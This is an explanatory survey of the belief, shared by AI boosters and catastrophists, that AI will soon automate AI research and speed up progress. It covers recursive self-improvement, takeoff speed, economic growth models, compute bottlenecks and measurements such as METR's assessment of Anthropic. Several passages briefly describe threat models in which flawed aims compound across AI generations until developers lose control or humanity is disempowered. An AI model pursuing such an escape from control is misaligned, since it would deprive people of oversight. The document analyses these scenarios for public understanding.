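# Shared assumptions between AI boosters and AI catastrophists

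## The two camps and the belief they are said to share

AI boosters and AI catastrophists are two loose groups in the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Boosters expect advanced AI to bring very large benefits, such as new medicines and much faster economic growth, and want companies to build it quickly. Catastrophists think advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it, meaning that people would survive but no longer decide what happens to them. The definitions overlap, since someone can expect AI to cure most diseases and want it built quickly while putting the chance of extinction at one in ten.

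Some observers think boosters and catastrophists disagree about whether advanced AI will be good for people, but agree that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI and that progress will then become very fast. This shared belief is a prediction about how research will go, and doesn't by itself imply that the outcome will be good or bad.

The same text can express both the hope and the fear. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare, then warns in the next sentence that it might raise the risk of humans losing control. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the overlap. He argues that the people who talk loudest about all-powerful AI are the ones building it, and that their warnings cast them as humanity's reluctant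 guardians, a role that calls for huge investment and little regulation. The thesis that the two camps share a belief does not depend on this claim about motives. Both camps could hold the belief sincerely, and it could be true.

### What the words mean

The predicted events would take place inside frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides staff, a laboratory needs compute, the hardware and processing time used to train and run models. Anthropic divides its staff's work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

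Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the simplest version. People build a system slightly better than themselves at designing AI, so it should be able to design a system better than itself. That second system should be able to design a third, and so on. The word "self" is a little loose here, because each system makes a successor and need not change itself.

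Companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do before it counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an explainer by Associated Press reporters, some count any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others count only AI that works towards that goal with full autonomy. RSI in the loose sense has existed for years, since John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic uses the strict definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. This has not happened yet, and Anthropic says it is "not inevitable". When a company announces progress towards RSI, it therefore helps to ask which definition it is using.

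The belief examined here falls somewhere between these definitions. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the view that AI systems will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and that the resulting feedback loop will dramatically speed up progress. "Most" allows for human supervisors. "Dramatically" is vaguer, and two people could both accept the statement while expecting quite different rates of progress.

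An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the term to the mathematician Irving John Good, who used it in 1965. Recursive self-improvement can also continue without an explosion. If AI systems design a better generation in twelve months, that generation designs the next in six, and the one after takes three, there is an explosion. If the rounds take twelve, fifteen and then twenty months because each improvement is harder to find than the last, the feedback loop is still running but there is no explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment, says only that the loop might produce an explosion under certain conditions.

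Several company heads now use a related word, "singularity", for the present moment. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* defines it as the point at which machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* is more exact and divides the idea into three parts: some quantity, such as the general intelligence of artificial agents; a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate; and a claim that the acceleration will cause a break in human history, which someone who accepts the acceleration can still doubt.

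Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that roughly equals human reasoning. Politicians do not always distinguish the two. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition would include a system that is only as good as people.

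The last term is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It matters more when AI builds AI, since a model with a slightly wrong aim might pass the fault on to its successor. Anthropic says that what would happen to alignment in a fully closed loop is one of the things it is least certain about. Models might be capable enough to solve the problem themselves, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. A booster and a catastrophist who agree on everything else can still disagree about which outcome to expect.

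### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, while a slow one lasts many years or decades. A timeline is the date by which someone expects a given level of AI. People often confuse takeoff speed with timelines, perhaps because "it will come soon" and "it will come suddenly" sound alike.

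An engineer might expect that by 2028 AI will be able to do everything a good human researcher can, which is a short timeline. But she also thinks a shortage of clever ideas never held the field back. Large experiments take weeks to run no matter who designs them, and chip factories take years to build. She therefore expects a slow takeoff, with another fifteen or twenty years passing before AI is far beyond the best people at nearly everything. Her colleague might have a long timeline and expect a fast takeoff, with no such AI researcher before 2050 and then superintelligence by the following spring. Some people in the field have argued that a short timeline and a slow takeoff are the safest combination, partly because an early start would leave less spare computing hardware that could make a sudden jump possible.

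The distinction helps in reading company announcements. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a timeline and leaves open what 2029 would look like. OpenAI is more guarded about speed. It writes that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not keep up with its staff's measured use of AI agents.

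Anthropic is similarly careful and describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because returns to scale run out or there is too little energy and compute. In the second, efficiency gains keep compounding while humans still set the direction of research and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, at a pace that depends on compute and on how quickly they find more efficient methods. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and reads its own evidence as pointing to the second future. A frontier laboratory can therefore expect considerable acceleration without predicting that AI systems will build their own successors.

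The normal-technology view holds that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, whatever happens inside the laboratories. In principle, this is compatible with a fast takeoff. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date the constitution sets. Axios similarly notes that companies have to redesign how they work before a better model helps them much. Williams therefore treats self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society as three separate predictions. The thesis about the two camps concerns self-improvement, and agreement on the other two would need separate evidence.

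### Four possible positions

Views on AI fall into four positions, depending on whether someone expects fast or slow progress once AI does most AI research, and whether they expect the outcome to be good or bad for people.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Within a few years AI improves itself far beyond human ability, and people get medicines and wealth that would otherwise have taken generations. | AI improves itself just as quickly, its developers lose control of it, and humanity dies out or loses its say over the future. |
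| Slow progress | AI gets better over decades, people and institutions have time to adapt, and most people end up better off. | AI gets better over decades while harm accumulates through lost jobs, surveillance and the concentration of power, with no sudden takeover. |

Public debates between boosters and catastrophists usually focus on whether advanced AI will turn out well or badly, so viewers may not realise that the two sides' shared expectation of fast, large-scale change is itself disputed. Williams describes a group he calls responsible sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. But they expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual than either camp supposes. Williams is broadly sympathetic to them, though he adds that none of their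 arguments is decisive and that they mostly concede the direction in which AI is heading.

People who worry about the bottom right complain instead about attention. O'Sullivan objects that talk of future superintelligence distracts from present problems, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. One can share that worry without having a view on takeoff speed.

The table is crude, because speed is a matter of degree and a careful person will spread some probability over all four cells. Other ways of sorting opinion don't match its cells neatly. Miotti, who works at the London group ControlAI, divides expert views into three doctrines. The extinction doctrine, which holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence, belongs in the top right if the takeoff is fast. The replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will automate a large share of human tasks without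 a transformation on that scale, fits the bottom row better. The dominance doctrine is harder to place. It holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority over everyone else, so whether the outcome counts as good depends on who wins and who is asked. President Trump came close to this view in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

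The table is crude, but it shows one consequence of the thesis. If boosters and catastrophists both belong in the top row, evidence that self-improvement is slow would count against both. It would move each camp down a row without changing their disagreement over the columns.

### From forums to company plans and bills

For years, few people outside a small circle used the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the idea in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. The book was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, and it introduces him as the foremost researcher on the subject. Salvaggio credits him with making the term popular. The LessWrong post with the bare version of the loop begins on the assumption that the forum's readers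 already know the idea.

In 2026 companies began to include recursive self-improvement (RSI) in descriptions of their plans. Anthropic subtitled its essay "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement, and its implications". OpenAI calls progress towards aligned RSI important for its mission, but admits in the same text that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. It also wants governments to require companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly. In *Research acceleration*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not spelled out the abbreviation, and joked that RSI was "their new AGI". Investors have followed, and Axios reports that a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

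The phrase reached Congress in the same year. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, presented a bill that would have a federal centre monitor how far AI systems can do AI research on their own (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). They presented it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Representative Ro Khanna would go further. He plans a bill that would, until federal safeguards exist, ban models that recursively self-improve, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*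 (Brakel, 2026) makes a similar demand for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit.

Once the phrase is in a bill, the choice between its strict and loose definitions has practical consequences. A ban using the strict definition would forbid something no company has yet done, while one using the loose definition would cover the ordinary practice of using one model to write code for the next.

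The thesis raises three questions. First, do both camps expect the same thing at roughly the same speed, or do they only use the same words? Second, what effect did the belief have on the founding and funding of the laboratories, and on the alliances that people have formed over AI policy? Third, what would a booster or a catastrophist have to give up if self-improvement turned out to be slow?

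## How self-improvement is supposed to make progress fast

The usual source for the belief is one paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

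The definition does not show that anyone can build such a machine. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The premise about design is easier to accept, although somebody still has to make the chips and run the experiments. The weak step is "unquestionably", since the gains may shrink from one round to the next. To rule this out, Good needed a further premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated one, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He called this the key issue in a passage quoted by Yudkowsky (2013) in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using economic models. In these, AI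 can take over AI research completely and still produce no explosion if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short.

Good added that human inventing could stop there only if the machine were "docile enough" to explain how people could control it. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already allowed that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Yet his 1965 paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A booster can quote that opening and treat docility as an engineering requirement that competent people will meet, while a catastrophist can accept every step and regard the condition as the whole problem, since nothing in the argument makes a machine docile. People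 who quote the paragraph often stop before the condition. Yudkowsky does, though he adds in a footnote that whether a powerful AI is a good thing depends on its goals.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of runaway self-improvement, but objected that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, thought it impractical to confine, and listed human extinction among the possible results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more hopeful. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he treated self-improving machines as the latest stage of a much longer trend, the "law of accelerating returns", in which each generation of technology helps to build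 the next. He put the singularity in 2045 and expected people to merge with their machines, which would make it less important for the machines to be docile.

### Three claims that people run together

The belief contains three claims, each stronger than the last. The speed-up claim is that AI speeds up AI research. The acceleration claim is that the resulting loop makes AI capability grow ever faster. The transformation claim is that the world outside the laboratories changes radically soon afterwards. Williams's term "self-improvement" covers the first two claims, but the first could easily be true without the second.

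Suppose AI makes every researcher at a laboratory three times as productive and the effect stays there. Progress jumps to a higher rate, then may slow again as the remaining ideas get harder. Nothing in this scenario makes each round of improvement faster than the last. Many technologies have helped to improve themselves without causing runaway progress. Better computer chips, for instance, have run better chip-design software for decades.

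Accelerating AI progress wouldn't necessarily transform the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce goods and services in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into self-improvement. Models' ability to cut the cost of a training run could improve faster and faster while their usefulness to a hospital or a building firm improves at the ordinary pace, perhaps because nobody has the data to teach them the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

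The time that physical tests take can also slow progress. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that discover things by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents picked better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time to finish in a digital domain and about 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk built this delay into the simulation, so the result illustrates how slow tests can hold back even an intelligent agent, but it cannot show how common such delays are. Slow adoption by firms and governments would add further delay.

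Even someone who accepts that the loop takes off has little guidance on what it would produce. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group whose members proposed very different safety conditions, from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the AI does not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much more powerful version of present AI that stays mostly in the digital world, some imagined an AI that runs factories and robots on its own, and others imagined one whose concepts people could not follow. Conitzer is not sure how anyone would argue that one of these outcomes is likely and another is not.

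### The growth model

Economists have turned the acceleration claim into a small piece of algebra. Let A stand for the level of software, meaning roughly how much AI research or other useful work a laboratory gets out of a fixed stock of compute. Let R stand for research effort, the effective number of researchers. Software then grows at the proportional rate

c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice the researchers give twice the rate of progress, and if it is below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

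With human researchers R depends on hiring. If AI does all the research, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

c · A^(λ−β)

with the factor of proportionality absorbed into c. Everything now turns on which exponent is larger. Economists usually write the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research. It tells how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next improvement costs, and growth accelerates. When r is below 1, growth fades, although AI is doing all the work and never stops improving.

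For example, if β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | about 242 months |
| 1 | none | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | about 70 months |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. Raising r modestly, from 0.8 to 1.2, cuts the time this takes from about twenty years to about six. An observer with noisy data could easily miss the difference early on, because the first two doublings take about 26 months at r = 0.8 and about 22 months at r = 1.2.

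The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. A field with r = 1.2 and β = 0.5 would therefore speed up only half as much with each doubling as the one in the table.

The model also breaks down if run for long enough. At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that this is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question. So r has to fall below 1 eventually, and no one knows how much progress would happen before then.

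### What the estimates of r look like

No laboratory has a closed loop, so researchers infer r from past growth. If research effort (R) and software (A) both grow at steady rates, then λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort therefore gives r. If research effort doubled once a year and software efficiency doubled 1.2 times a year, r would be 1.2.

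Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did a calculation of this kind for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, using the number of people who publish in a field as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues give in a note, are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a loop that fades.

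Chan and colleagues average the central values, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's worth at the present pace would take five weeks. They state that this assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottleneck.

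Other estimates are closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and that research inputs, in which they include compute, did too.

How fast efficiency grows is disputed. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs to a factor of 10 a year for all software improvements combined. If inputs triple annually, these would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. The estimates measure somewhat different things, but the central values of r are mostly at or a little above 1, and nearly all the intervals extend well below 1. An explosion after full automation is therefore plausible, but the estimates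 don't justify confidence either way.

It isn't clear whether the estimates of r are too high or too low. They come from years when compute grew enormously, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the added compute, in which case the true r on fixed compute would be lower. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that laboratories make after the main training run, and including those would raise r.

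### Compute as a bottleneck

Finding a better training method takes experiments as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI makes thought abundant while the supply of compute stays fixed, there may be too few experiments for the extra thought to help much.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, careful experimental design can make up for scarce compute. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding compute doesn't help, just as hiring more bus drivers without buying more buses doesn't carry more passengers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for frontier AI research with two models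 and got opposite results. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and the loop could accelerate. In the other, where experiments grow along with the largest training runs, σ is close to zero, and more researchers alone would not be enough.

The dispute therefore narrows to whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that automated researchers might learn to do it better. They also concede that more efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves. Such algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion, so an experiment that must keep pace with the frontier still uses the same share of the available compute.

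Some improvements also bring large gains only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, helps a lot when training compute is plentiful and only a little when it is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability as long as A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, further improvements to the algorithms have no effect, and capability stays at T² until someone builds more data centres.

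Compute can also grow, because better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips and may keep the loop going. But this depends on chip factories and power supplies, so it is much slower than changing software. The largest training runs can also take three months or more. In the worked example, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 lasts about as long as one such run. To go faster, laboratories would have to shorten the runs or keep improving a model they had already trained.

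### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, as does a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation. But people may still have to do some of the work for a long time, and the slowest part of the research could then limit overall progress.

Tadepalli splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Older models of AI progress treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers add up to a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

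In Tadepalli's model the tasks complement each other, so extra work on one does not make up for neglect of another. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff would produce alone. Here σ measures how well progress on one task substitutes for progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The ceiling is then about six times the human level when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. If AI's share stays fixed, the explosion therefore eventually stops, but it can continue if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough, even if that share never reaches zero.

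An explosion now requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, and the lower return determines the outcome. Efficiency gains alone are limited by the tasks humans still have to do, and capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks without adding researchers. Tadepalli's central estimate for the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulated cases. An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulated cases, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. These estimates leave out the compute needed to run experiments, so the possible shortage that Whitfill and Wu describe would be an additional constraint.

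The capability figure is based on the length of software and research tasks that models can complete. Salvaggio argues that recent gains come largely from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which include coding but not choosing a hypothesis. He cites a test in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers and the papers' human authors graded their attempts. The agents managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed. If the tasks left for people are mostly open-ended, capability may grow more slowly than the trend in measurable tasks suggests.

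The result might then be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If two steps of training each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, making that step a thousand times more efficient roughly doubles overall efficiency, and the gain ends there. They also calculate that, for the loop to be strong enough before automation is complete, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is about 9% at most, though they think it is rising.

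### Ideas that get harder to find

In fields from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicate text from training data. The growth model represents this increasing difficulty with β, and every estimate of r already allows for it. People who raise it as an objection to the model would therefore have to argue that β will be larger in the future than it was in the past.

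Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over a version of this question long before anyone had estimates of r. Yudkowsky compares the loop to a nuclear reactor, in which everything depends on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. In the first reactor k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, whereas slightly below 1 it would have levelled off. (The comparison is loose, because a reactor with a constant k above 1 grows at a steady percentage rate, while an r above 1 makes the percentage itself rise.)

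On the pessimistic view, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in ability takes exponentially more effort, and millions of artificial John von Neumanns get only a little more done than one. He answers that the evolutionary step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder to improve. People have also never been able to use scientific advances to make their neurons faster, as an AI could. He admits that this is a great simplification, and natural selection is a doubtful guide to how hard it is to improve training algorithms.

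Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, looks at the whole economy instead. It weighs the exhaustion of easy ideas against a larger economy's ability to explore more ideas. As Yudkowsky reconstructs Hanson's position, without Hanson's confirmation, any single AI would contribute only a tiny part of the world's progress in computer science. Growth would then rise smoothly across the economy, and no single machine would race ahead of everyone else.

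A recent calculation weakens the premise that a single project must be small. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Chan and colleagues divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces when doing a day of a researcher's work, and get the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI of expert quality would cost no more to run than present models. But even 2 million is far more than the few thousand researchers a frontier laboratory employs. This supports Yudkowsky's view of how much one organisation could do, though it doesn't show how much 20 million researchers would discover. Even Hanson expected change that was fast by ordinary standards, with a machine economy doubling in size every month to every year.

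### What "slow takeoff" means

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave a checkable definition of slow and fast takeoff based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the first one-year doubling comes without a complete four-year doubling before it.

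Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. In its best sustained stretch, from 1950 to the early 1970s, the world economy grew by roughly 5% a year and took about 15 years to double. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would thus begin with growth almost four times as fast as the record, and would later include a year in which the world produced twice as much as in the year before. Someone who predicts a slow takeoff expects AI to change the economy a great deal before superintelligence exists.

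Other writers define "fast" much more strictly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Luuk quotes, defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or less. The accelerating case in the worked example takes 70 months to produce a thousandfold improvement, so it is not fast by either standard. Christiano's measure depends on world output, so one cannot use it to classify this case without knowing how output changed during those months.

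## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

No laboratory has fully automated AI research yet, so the available measurements cover partial automation, in which AI does much of the work and people still decide what to try. The most thorough measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

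### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

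The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR limits the conclusion to well-specified tasks and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

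Outsiders would struggle to reproduce the 1.9 estimate because it depends on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the data from public models alone also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

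METR then estimated how much of the extra speed came from AI. Another possible explanation was that Anthropic had started to use more compute. In the spring, Todd had raised the possibility, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos was a single data point produced by an unusually large training run. METR saw the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the result is about 1.3. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and it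 is hard to check because there is no comparable case of Anthropic working without AI in 2026.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

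It helps that the evaluators seem not to have expected this result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In an older survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, would accelerate threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8%. That 8% now looks low, although METR's doubling doesn't settle the forecast, because it concerns a different quantity and falls short of threefold.

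### Code, surveys and completed tasks

Five months before METR's assessment, in June 2026, Anthropic had published figures of its own in *When AI builds itself*.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times that level (second quarter of 2026) |
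| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |

The first two rows are the most famous and probably the least informative. Lines of code measure quantity, and a model can easily write three hundred lines where a careful engineer would have written eighty. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The share of code written by AI also depends on what one counts. Anthropic's leaders have spoken of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged into the company's codebase. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an early version of the 90% claim.

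A large speedup in coding can also produce a much smaller speedup in research. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of the former time, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. The slower steps limit the overall gain, which engineers call Amdahl's law. The half is invented, but the example shows how one company could produce eight times as much code while making twice as much progress. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a new bottleneck.

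Surveys of researchers have problems too. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had objected that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people have difficulty judging such effects. METR's caution comes partly from its own experiments. FeedBagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* reports that one METR study found AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, then decided that its data gave an unreliable signal.

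OpenAI has moved closer to measuring research itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, it estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved inference code, which runs finished models.

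Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise because the agents improve or because staff learn what not to give them. The rate can also understate progress if staff respond to better agents by delegating harder work. OpenAI's September figures show that staff did delegate higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on, which makes the doubling more impressive. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the same figures involved at least one human intervention.

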